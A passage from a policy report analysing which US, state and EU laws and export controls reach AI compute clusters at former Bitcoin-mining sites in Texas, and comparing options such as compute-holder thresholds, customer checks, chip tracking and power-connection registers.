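| IREN's Horizon 1 | 47,500 | 47% | 94% |
| Two Horizon buildings joined | 95,000 | 94% | 188% |
| All four Horizon buildings joined | 190,000 | 188% | 376% |
| Denton | 253,000 | 250% | 501% |
| Corsicana at full power | 835,000 | 827% | 1,653% |

IREN's first building would have been below the threshold on either reading, though only slightly with 8-bit numbers. The company would still have had to report by late 2026, because it was then installing chips in the other three buildings and upgrading the network so that all 200 megawatts could support frontier models. Its Australian headquarters would not have exempted it, since the proposal covered anyone located in the United States.

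Under the proposal, CoreWeave would have reported the cluster at Denton, and Anthropic would report the one at Corsicana. Their landlords, Core Scientific and Riot, would probably have had nothing to report, because the proposal defined a cluster as machines and the network between them, which the landlords don't have.

The threshold was too high to cover a chip owner early in its growth. The 5,000 H100s that CoreWeave helped Inflection assemble in 2023 had only 5% of the peak speed needed to meet it.

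President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department never finalized the cluster proposal, so a company can now build a cluster of any size in Texas without reporting the cluster's computing capacity to the federal government.

### The plan to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the same bureau proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing over the internet. They would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and report any that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The rule would have applied to both bare machines and managed clusters.

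The rule would have covered IREN's American business and CoreWeave as sellers of computing, but not Hut 8 and Riot, which lease out space to tenants who bring their own computers. It also would not have applied to most of IREN's signed business, because the customers, Microsoft and Nvidia, are American.

This proposal never became final either. It had a second legal basis, an order on foreign cyberattacks that Trump signed in January 2021. Trump's 2025 revocation left that order in place, so Commerce could return to the idea without a new law.

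### Laws that bind the developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer.

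A frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

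New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, with the same 10^26 threshold and a focus on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it crosses the threshold, must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025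 have until August 2027 to comply.

The 200-megawatt example site from the previous section would cross the EU threshold after about 39 hours of training and California's after 16 days.

### Why the duties move with the lab

SB 53 applies to whoever trains the model, and the EU law applies to whoever puts it on the European market, even if the provider and its computers are outside Europe. None of these three laws depends on who owns the building or the chips. So when Anthropic moves a training run from a hyperscaler's data center to Corsicana, it keeps all of its duties under them. Riot takes on no duties under these laws because it neither trains the model nor offers it to anyone.

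A GPU cloud does not count as a frontier developer for the same reason. IREN may own every chip used in a training run and replace the ones that fail, but its customer decides what to train. IREN would become a frontier developer only if it trained a model for itself.

These laws can still affect a landlord through its lease. The EU law requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to protect the model's "physical infrastructure" as well as the model, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they secure unreleased models. A lab in a rented building can't do that alone, so its contract with the landlord has to cover who can enter the hall, who can reach the cooling controls and how fast the landlord must report a break-in. If the landlord doesn't meet those terms, the regulator's case is against the lab, which has a claim against the landlord.

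SB 53 protects certain employees of a frontier developer, mainly those who work on safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger. That protection doesn't extend to the host's workers at a leased site, so a Riot technician at Rockdale who reported such a danger would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law.

These laws name no companies, so they are not a narrow regime in the strict sense. A startup that spent $168 million on IREN's chips and passed 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer under California's SB 53. With revenue below $500 million, it would have to produce the reports on models and incidents but not the framework. But nobody has to tell California about the run while it is under way. IREN has no duty to report it, and the developer's first public document is due only when it releases the model.

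Kaplan's disclosure about Claude suggests that SB 53 has another weakness because many new models may fall below its threshold. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, they weren't frontier models under the law, and Anthropic didn't owe California a report on each one. Anthropic still has its other duties if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. The EU threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models, and the Commission can also designate models below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

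Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't overturn those laws itself, because that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Export controls and chips that stay in Texas

The federal government's main AI computing measures of 2026 restrict where American chips may be exported and, since November, whom a foreign data center may serve with them. None of these measures restores the cluster reports.

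The basic controls date from October 2022. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there, even if the buyer's data center is elsewhere. Some sellers apparently doubted that this still applied, and the bureau confirmed it on May 31, 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the requirement depends on where the parent is headquartered, wherever the company receiving the chips is located. However, Quartz reported that it covers only destinations outside the United States. A Chinese-owned miner would not need an export license to buy Nvidia chips for a site in Texas.

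Direct sales to China became easier in the meantime. A January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China.

Renting was a larger gap in the export rules. In 2009, the bureau advised that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014. Data centers could therefore legally give remote access to customers in countries where they could not have shipped the chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

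A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes part of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license for chips bound for "overseas data centers" if they know the data center will supply a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that already serves such customers has until February 17, 2027 to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

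The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format it uses. An H100 scores about 15,800, so 760 of them reach the threshold. That is less than 1% of the cluster size that companies would have had to report under the 2024 proposal. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers much more than frontier training. The threshold applies to the combined computing power of data centers that work as one, so a customer can't stay below it by dividing its work among linked sites.

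The rule treats former miners differently depending on where their sites and headquarters are:

- IREN needs no new license for chips at Childress. At Prince George, in British Columbia, it would need one before it rented the equivalent of more than 760 H100s to a Chinese company. This holds even for chips that it brought to Canada for another customer, because the rule also covers later changes of use.
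- Bitdeer now needs a license for new advanced chips in Singapore or Malaysia. The rule adds both countries, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, to those where any buyer needs a license unless it has an American headquarters or parent. The eight Nvidia systems that Bitdeer was adding in Malaysia in late 2025 would score about 23 million, nearly twice the threshold for serving Chinese customers.
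- CoreWeave has planned sites in Indonesia but is American, so its suppliers can ship chips there without this license if they file reports.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the rule's target as data centers "in third countries". A cluster in Texas is in neither China nor a third country. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the earlier position on renting without overturning it entirely, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent from IREN at Childress.

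Other law bars Americans from knowingly supporting foreign weapons of mass destruction programs or certain military intelligence work, even if they export nothing. IREN would break that law if it knew its customer was training a model for such a purpose. Serving an ordinary Chinese AI company would not break it.

The November rule also removed a control that could have applied when the customer moved the finished model to its own country. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. It would also have required a license to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of many unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally repeals most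 of it, including the control on weights.

### Bills on remote customers

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear power to control foreign use of American chips over a network. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when Commerce issued its own rule in November. The bill matters for Texas because it would let the department regulate the use itself, even if the chip never crosses a border. Commerce could then require IREN or CoreWeave to get a license before serving certain foreign customers from an American site. The bill would not cover a landlord unless it also sold computing.

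A weaker bill followed in June. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. It would cover the same companies as the Remote Access Security Act but wouldn't require them to do anything. The bill might help a GPU cloud that worries about breaking a promise of confidentiality when it reports a customer, but one that doesn't want to know its customers could ignore it.

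### What the Chip Security Act leaves out

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips by making it possible to check where they are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for any covered chip "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would have to show whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. It could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits of the buyer's data center.

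A chip that Dell delivers to Childress doesn't fit that description. It isn't an export, and "in-country" refers to transfers within a foreign country. For a site in Texas, the committee text therefore leaves out:

- any mechanism on the chips, and any inspection of the hall;
- the duty to report when a mechanism can't confirm a chip's location or when someone may have tampered with it;
- the record of locations and end users that Commerce may keep, which covers exported chips only.

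IREN could end up having to prove the location of its chips in British Columbia while nobody checks the location of a much larger number in Texas. Thieves who took chips from Texas and shipped them to China would break export law, but the bill would not have required those chips to have any feature that would reveal the theft.

Manufacturers might close part of this gap for convenience. If Nvidia builds location checks into the software of every chip it sells, chips in Texas will have them too, though the bill wouldn't require anyone to switch them on there. If Nvidia relies on audits, which the bill also permits, chips sold in the United States won't gain any location checks.

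Even for exported chips, the bill would work slowly. If it became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not be in place until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving a smuggler time to move the evidence.

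The technical dispute is mainly about a method that locates a chip by timing signals. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells an *MIT Technology Review* report. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

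Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have less at stake than either side. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, finds that location checks are affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators useful leads. It also warns of significant shortcomings that have had too little attention, and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious signals. Given these findings, "infeasible" looks like an exaggeration. But location checks wouldn't show what a chip is computing, so they would be of limited use against a training run at a known address in Texas.

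The bill's final wording was still unsettled in early December. Supporters of other bills often try to attach them to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year. A move in July sought to add three export-control measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and Newsroom America lists the Chip Security Act among the three under consideration in the Senate. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Committee members wanted the measures in the package but had not yet secured their inclusion, so the March text remains the best guide to what the law might contain.

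Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Because it would regulate operation instead of export, it could cover Childress and Denton. The duty would again fall not on the landlord but on whoever runs the chips, meaning IREN, CoreWeave or Anthropic.

### What the site owner has to obey

Site owners have many legal duties, but almost none concern the computing done at their sites. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for data-center developers, lists three growing sets of federal requirements.

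The foreign-investment review that forced MineOne off its land in Wyoming can apply to a landlord or a GPU cloud if the company has foreign owners or investors, or if a foreign buyer wants land near a military base. American owners normally have nothing to file, however many chips their site holds.

The Justice Department's Data Security Program could also reach a converted site. It limits how China and other countries of concern can access bulk sensitive personal data about Americans. A landlord that can't read its tenant's data will rarely trigger it, though a GPU cloud with a foreign maintenance contractor might.

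Export controls are the third. WilmerHale advises data-center companies to check the identity and purposes of tenants as well as cloud customers. For a site in Texas, these checks are sensible protection against helping a smuggler, who might rent a hall, fill it with chips and then ship them abroad. The advice doesn't amount to a general legal duty to find out who is training which models.

State electricity law comes closer to regulating a site by size. Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 6 covers new grid connections for users of at least 75 megawatts. Users connected after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power during a grid emergency. Older mining connections, such as the one Riot has used at Corsicana since 2024, may escape that requirement. The law lets officials switch off a large data center to prevent a blackout, but not because of what an AI model running there might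 do.

Miners have also resisted attempts to collect data on their sites. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Riot and an industry group sued, a judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and within weeks the agency agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had received. The lawsuit challenged the agency's use of an emergency procedure, so the outcome doesn't rule out a survey that follows the normal steps. A government could face similar opposition if it tried to compile a list of large AI sites.

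### The instruments side by side

The last column shows whether each law reaches an American site such as Childress or Denton. "Cloud" means a GPU cloud that owns its chips, and "developer" means the company that trains the model, whether it leases the site or rents the chips.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Trigger | Status, early December 2026 | Whom it reaches at a Texas site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
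| Executive Order 14110 and 2024 reporting proposal | Developers and cluster owners | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations a second | Order revoked January 2025; proposal never final | Would have reached cloud and developer |
| 2024 customer-identification proposal | Sellers of cloud computing | A foreign customer | Never final | Would have reached cloud |
| California SB 53 | Developers | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 | Developer only |
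| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large developers | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developer only |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models | Model on the EU market; more duties above 10^25 operations | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Developer only |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters of chips and weights | Chip exports; weights above 10^26 operations | Formally repealed November 2026 | Nobody now |
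| Export license for Chinese-headquartered buyers | Exporters and resellers | Advanced chips going to such a buyer outside the US | In force since November 2023 | Nobody while the chips stay |
| Remote-access rule | Exporters and foreign data centers | Over 12 million units of performance for customers from embargoed countries | In force since November 19, 2026 | Nobody; reaches cloud abroad |
| Remote Access Security Act | Companies that give remote access | Foreign use that Commerce chooses to control | Passed the House; not law by mid-November | Could reach cloud |
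| Cloud Security Act | Nobody; permits reports | Suspected misuse by a foreign adversary | Introduced June 2026 | Cloud, if it volunteers |
| Chip Security Act, March 2026 text | Companies that export or move chips abroad | Export of a covered chip, or transfer abroad | Under negotiation for the defense bill | Nobody |
| Foreign-investment review | Foreign investors and the businesses they buy into | Foreign control, some smaller stakes, or land near sensitive sites | In force | Landlord or cloud with foreign owners |
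| Justice Department data program | Americans who handle bulk sensitive data | Access by a country of concern | In force since April 2025 | Whoever controls the data, seldom the landlord |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Large electricity users and utilities | New connection of 75 megawatts or more | In force since 2025 | Whoever holds the grid connection, usually the landlord |

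## What the cases share, and whom a narrow regime would miss

At a converted site in Texas, the main AI laws in force bind the developer, whoever that is. A narrow regime would bind only the labs and hyperscalers on a list. Its coverage of former miners' sites would depend on how often one of those companies is involved, and in what role.

A site in Ward County, Texas, also belongs in the comparison because its contracts are unusually well documented. Ionic Digital, which grew out of the bankruptcy of Celsius Mining, shut down its Bitcoin mine there in late 2025 and leased the site to Nscale, a GPU cloud. TheEnergyMag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site* (2025) describes Nscale as a spinoff from the Bitcoin miner Arkon Energy. Nscale is filling the site with Nvidia chips for Microsoft.

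In the table, "customer" means a company that uses chips which someone else installed or runs.

| Site or business | Power and buildings | AI chips | Running the cluster | Models | A narrow regime applies through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot, Corsicana and Rockdale | Riot | Anthropic (probably, at Rockdale) | Anthropic (probably, at Rockdale) | Anthropic's | The tenant, Anthropic |
| Cipher, Black Pearl | Cipher | Probably Amazon | Probably Amazon | Undisclosed | The tenant, Amazon |
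| Crusoe, Abilene | Crusoe and its investors | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI's | The chip owner, Oracle, and its customer, OpenAI |
| Hut 8, River Bend | Hut 8 | Undisclosed, possibly a finance company | Fluidstack | Anthropic's | The customer, Anthropic |
| Core Scientific, Denton | Core Scientific | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | OpenAI's, by press accounts | The customer, OpenAI |
| Ionic, Ward County | Ionic | Nscale | Nscale | Undisclosed | The customer, Microsoft |
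| IREN, four Horizon buildings | IREN | IREN | IREN and Microsoft | Undisclosed | The customer, Microsoft |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | Undisclosed | Fluidstack | Probably Anthropic's | The customer, if it is Anthropic |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point and December lease | Hut 8 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The tenant, if it is on the list |
| Core Scientific, other CoreWeave sites | Core Scientific, with exceptions | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | Undisclosed | Unknown |
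| Core Scientific, AMD and unnamed cloud provider | Core Scientific | AMD, its customers or the cloud provider | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No one so far |
| CoreWeave, customers such as IBM and Cohere | Mostly other companies | CoreWeave | CoreWeave | The customers' | No one |
| IREN, other customers | IREN | IREN, some through leases | IREN or the customer | Nvidia's, an unnamed lab's and others' | The lab; otherwise no one |
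| Bitdeer's AI cloud | Probably other companies, at least in part | Bitdeer | Bitdeer | Undisclosed | No one known |

The former miner never brings a site under the regime. At River Bend, Denton, Ward County and Childress, the customer is the only listed company, so the regime covers the computing only while that customer's contract lasts.

River Bend's chips may belong to yet another party. measuredai's *Neoclouds* reports that a financing platform organised by Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone is borrowing about $35 billion to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chips will go to sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, the four states where Fluidstack has its sites.

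### Most of the leased capacity probably has a listed user

The argument that a narrow regime would miss little starts with the size of the known leases. Core Scientific, Hut 8, Riot, Cipher, TeraWulf and Ionic have leased out roughly 4,600 megawatts in the deals covered here, and IREN's Microsoft contract brings the total to about 4,800. A few of these figures are for grid power rather than IT capacity, so the shares below are approximate.

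Filings or press reports name a leading lab or a hyperscaler as the user of nearly half of that capacity. Another 15% is at three Fluidstack sites in New York and Texas. Anthropic began its $50 billion data-center program with Fluidstack in those states, according to measuredai. If Anthropic uses all three sites, the share with a leading lab or hyperscaler as its user rises to about 62%. Hut 8's unnamed tenants account for 19%. The last 19% is split among AMD, an unnamed cloud provider and CoreWeave sites whose users are not public.

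The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out Abilene, which serves OpenAI. It also leaves out a Kentucky campus that Anthropic leased directly from TeraWulf for about $19 billion over 20 years.

This pattern is likely to last, because lenders prefer tenants or guarantors with strong credit, and few companies outside the list have it.

But a narrow regime could cover a high share of the capacity and still miss a lot of computing power. If it covered 90% of the 4,800 megawatts, the remaining 480 would be enough for nine clusters the size of IREN's first Horizon building, each of which could perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

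### Whom the list leaves out

A former miner that owns its chips can sell computing time to anyone, and CoreWeave already has a large customer that a narrow regime would miss. measuredai reports a $6 billion contract with Jane Street, a trading firm. At $2.40 per H100-hour, that buys 2.5 billion hours, about 35 times what a training run of 10^26 operations needs. Jane Street presumably wants the chips for trading, and there is no sign that it plans a general-purpose model, but a narrow regime would not require anyone to check.

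The same gap exists at GPU clouds that never mined Bitcoin. Nebius, once part of the Russian internet company Yandex, signed a contract worth over $1 billion with the startup Reflection AI in July 2026. The contract would pay for about six such runs.

Much work remains between signing a contract and running a cluster. Poolside, IREN's first AI customer, planned a 2,000-megawatt campus in West Texas with CoreWeave as its anchor tenant. CoreWeave pulled out after Poolside missed the deadline for getting its first cluster running.

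Unnamed tenants are a smaller problem than they seem, because a listed lab has to obey the rules whether or not the public knows where its computers are. Secrecy matters when the tenant is not on the list, because then no regulator has a reason to look. About three-quarters of the $35.4 billion in base-term lease value that secwatch.observer lists for Hut 8 comes from customers Hut 8 hasn't named, but some tenants' names come out quickly. Riot left its Corsicana tenant unnamed only briefly, and Insider Monkey's *Riot Platforms (RIOT) & CleanSpark (CLSK)* named Anthropic as the tenant in the earlier Rockdale lease within a week.

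The list would also go out of date. A 2023 list of large operators would have included neither Nscale nor Fluidstack. Nscale launched about two years ago and, by measuredai's count, plans to install roughly 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for Microsoft in the United States and Europe, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. Fluidstack manages more than 100,000 chips, and its customers include Anthropic, Mistral, Poolside and Black Forest Labs.

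Some of the announced growth is doubtful. Nscale says about 104,000 of its chips will go to Ward County, where it first leased 234 megawatts of grid power. Under measuredai's assumption about losses, that is enough for about 167 megawatts of computers. At the density of IREN's Horizon buildings, the site would hold about 64,000 chips, or 88,000 after a planned expansion.

A regulator could update the list every year. That might be enough to catch companies like Nscale, which announced the Ward County project in October 2025 and planned to install the chips over the next 12 to 18 months. But an annual review based on press releases could easily have missed CoreWeave in 2022.

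### When a tenant fails

A site can also leave the regime after it opens. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) sets out what happens at Lake Mariner, a former Bitcoin mine in upstate New York, if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Suppose Fluidstack goes bankrupt in 2033, about seven years into its ten-year lease on a 162-megawatt building there.

1. TeraWulf's subsidiary, the landlord, notifies Google immediately. Google has 30 days to check the facts and choose what to do.
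2. Google may pay the overdue rent and take over the lease. During the first six years it would have had no choice, unless the installed equipment could use less than half of the agreed power. In the seventh year it can refuse.
3. If Google refuses or doesn't reply, the lease ends and Google owes the landlord a termination fee. In return, Google receives a stake in the landlord equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing the site.
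4. Google has up to 120 days to remove any equipment it owns.
5. The landlord looks for a new tenant. The agreement puts no limits on whom it may choose.

A company outside the regime could now rent the building. It would need its own chips, and at the price IREN paid, enough chips for 162 megawatts would cost about $4.7 billion. A well-funded startup, a trading firm or a company backed by a foreign government might find the money. If the building were filled at OpenAI's 2025 density, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days. Chips sold in 2033 should be much faster.

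Google might have some say in choosing the new tenant. According to measuredai, the fee depends on the landlord's remaining debt, most of which will still be outstanding when the bonds come due. Google's stake could therefore be large, although the agreement doesn't specify any voting rights.

Another company might also step in before the lease ends. TeraWulf signed similar agreements with other companies that provide equipment for the site, according to its August 2025 notice to investors. These companies, which TeraWulf hasn't named, can fix Fluidstack's defaults and, in some circumstances, take over the leases.

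In a 2029 bankruptcy, by contrast, Google would have to become the tenant if the building were mostly full. It would have to let any Fluidstack customer with a contract for at least 200 megawatts stay for up to a year, and could then use the space itself. The computing would move to a hyperscaler, which a narrow regime covers. Google could also end the lease early after taking it over, but TeraWulf's filing omits the exhibit that sets out the conditions for doing so.

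If Fluidstack pays its rent but breaks some other term, such as a security requirement, Google can take over the lease but doesn't have to. If Google declines, the landlord gets no termination fee. A landlord with large debts would be reluctant to evict a paying tenant on those terms, so regulators shouldn't count on landlords to enforce rules about computing.

Other sites have similar protection. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the Ward County lease within 30 days, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the first five years' rent. Google's backstop at River Bend has no disclosed cap, according to measuredai. These terms make it likely that a hyperscaler would take over a failed GPU cloud's building, at least in the early years.

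The end of a chip contract is a more likely route out of the regime. Microsoft's contract at Childress runs into 2031. When it ends, IREN will still own 76,000 chips in a working cluster, with the network and staff to run it. A new customer could start within days, without buying any hardware, and perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days. IREN would need only its lenders' agreement to accept that customer.

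Chip contracts also end much more often than leases. measuredai puts most chip contracts at two to three years and the longest at five, while GPU clouds lease their buildings for 10 to 15 years. The same building may therefore serve three or more sets of customers before its landlord has to find a new tenant. A government that wants to track these changes in customers needs information from whoever rents out the chips.

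### What four alternatives would catch

A government could widen a narrow regime in at least four ways. It could apply its rules to everyone who holds a large amount of AI compute, make compute providers check their customers, register large sites based on their power connections, or require mechanisms in the chips. The table applies each to cases from the earlier sections.

| Case | Rule for large holders | Customer checks | Power register | Mechanisms in chips |
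|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Corsicana | Yes | If the rule covers self-supply | The site | If fitted |
| OpenAI at Denton | CoreWeave, as chip owner | Yes | The site | If fitted |
| A startup renting from IREN | IREN, but not the startup | Yes | The site | If fitted |
| Hut 8's unnamed tenants | Once they have chips | If they rent out or supply compute | The site | If fitted |
| CoreWeave's first large clusters | Only with a low threshold | Yes | Probably not | No |
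| A building with a new tenant after a default | Once the tenant has chips | If the tenant rents out or supplies compute | Yes, if owners must report changes | If fitted |
| Bitdeer's chips in Asia | No, too few | Probably not, under a US rule | No | If fitted |

### Binding everyone who holds enough chips

The threshold in the abandoned 2024 reporting proposal was too high to cover a chip owner early in its growth. A government could set a lower threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 5.5 megawatts. This threshold would have covered CoreWeave by 2023 and IREN by 2025. A cluster of that size would take about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, so the lower threshold would mainly give early warning of fast-growing companies.

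The rule would have to define who "holds" a chip. Fluidstack rents its five American sites through five separate companies, and a finance vehicle may own the chips that Anthropic uses there. If each legal entity counted separately, a large operator could stay below the threshold. The rule would need to count affiliated companies' chips together and cover whoever controls the chips as well as their legal owner.

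Companies already know how many chips they have, so reporting would take them little work. Checking the reports would be more work for the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests spot checks and a chip registry, in which companies report each sale or transfer of an advanced chip. Officials could then compare the chips a company reports owning with the chips its suppliers report selling to it.

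The main opposition to the 2024 version was political. In its platform that year, the Republican Party promised to repeal the executive order behind it, which the party said hindered AI innovation. GPU clouds would also worry about competitors learning how much capacity they have and plan to build.

A rule of this kind identifies the owners of large clusters, but not their customers. IREN would report its 76,000 chips, but the government would not know who rented them after Microsoft.

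### Making compute providers check their customers

Customer checks would supply that missing name. Heim and colleagues propose treating compute providers somewhat like banks, which must verify their customers' identities, keep records and block illegal transfers. A provider would secure the models on its machines, record how much computing each large customer uses, verify what customers tell the government, and cut off those who break the rules.

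Much of this requires only information that providers already have. The number of rented chips and the length of the rental give an upper limit on a customer's training compute. For a closer estimate, the provider can use counters inside the chips, traffic between machines or electricity use. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one, without reading the customer's code or data. They cite the published policies of CoreWeave and Fluidstack, among others, as evidence that providers already collect such data.

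A provider couldn't tell from these measurements what data a model is learning from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Customers could also disguise a training run by changing how their software uses the chips.

Former miners complicate the proposal because Heim and colleagues focus on companies that "own and operate" data centers. At Denton, the owner and operator are different companies, and the duty would have to fall on CoreWeave because Core Scientific has no access to the machines. The duty would also have to pass down a chain of resellers, so that IREN would check Fluidstack and Fluidstack would check its own customers.

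At Corsicana, by contrast, Anthropic will be both provider and developer, with no outside company to check it. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover developers that supply their own computing. They also recommend extra scrutiny and whistleblower protection where a provider and a developer are closely linked, because both gain from false reports. Meter readings from Riot or the utility could provide an independent check on how much computing is possible.

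A developer might also split a run among several providers so that none sees the whole. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that this would be hard. They expected the next generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep each share below a threshold set just above existing models. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude weakens that argument, because it suggests that a developer could train a frontier model at one provider without reaching 10^26 operations.

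*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a scheme could extend abroad, using public information on 775 existing and planned data-center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% by investment value. The US government could therefore use its authority over American companies to regulate a large share of foreign computing. However, the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, or 36% by value. These shares are rough because the data ends in 2024 and the study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power.

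How far a US rule reaches a former miner depends partly on the company's nationality. The rule could apply to CoreWeave in Indonesia, but it would have less power over Bitdeer in Malaysia or IREN in Canada. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could drive customers to providers elsewhere, and they suggest offering advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar rules. This approach would depend on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chipmaking.

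The main objections are about privacy and competitiveness. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications said that identifying every foreign cloud customer would do little against cyberattacks and would hurt American providers. Heim and colleagues avoid much of that harm by limiting the checks to customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. Providers usually know customers of that size well already. IREN collects prepayments and negotiates multi-year contracts, so an identity check and a compute record would add little work.

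Of the four approaches, this one covers the gap best. It would identify a startup that rented IREN's chips after Microsoft left, and such a rental is the most plausible way for a former miner to serve a frontier developer that isn't on the list.

### Registering sites by their power connection

Texas already has a register of large Bitcoin mines. Under a 2023 state law, the Public Utility Commission adopted a rule in November 2024 that requires mines using more than 75 megawatts on the main Texas grid to register. Operators must report each mine's location, ownership and electricity demand, and can be fined up to $25,000 a day if they don't. The register is meant to help the grid operator plan for demand.

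A similar threshold would work fairly well for AI. At Denton's ratio of grid power to IT capacity, 75 megawatts of grid power supports about 50 megawatts of computers, the capacity of IREN's first Horizon building. But the Texas law covers only facilities that mine virtual currency. A mine that switches entirely to AI no longer fits the definition, so the state could lose its registration record for the site just as the site becomes relevant to AI policy. Lawmakers could fix this by basing registration on power use and asking facilities what they use the power for.

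The federal survey of miners that Riot helped to stop in early 2024 went much worse. The Energy Information Administration had estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, and it ordered 82 companies to answer questions about their operations. It used an emergency procedure to skip the usual public comment period, citing the rising price of bitcoin and the risk of strain on the grid in cold weather. When it dropped the survey, it agreed to allow 60 days of public comment on any new proposal.

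The two precedents suggest that the procedure for creating a register matters more than the questions on it. Texas took more than a year to turn a law into a working rule, and its register survived. The federal agency tried to start within weeks and ended up with no data. Miners would probably object to an AI register too, since power use reveals something about a company's costs and plans, but they would have a weaker case against one that a legislature had approved.

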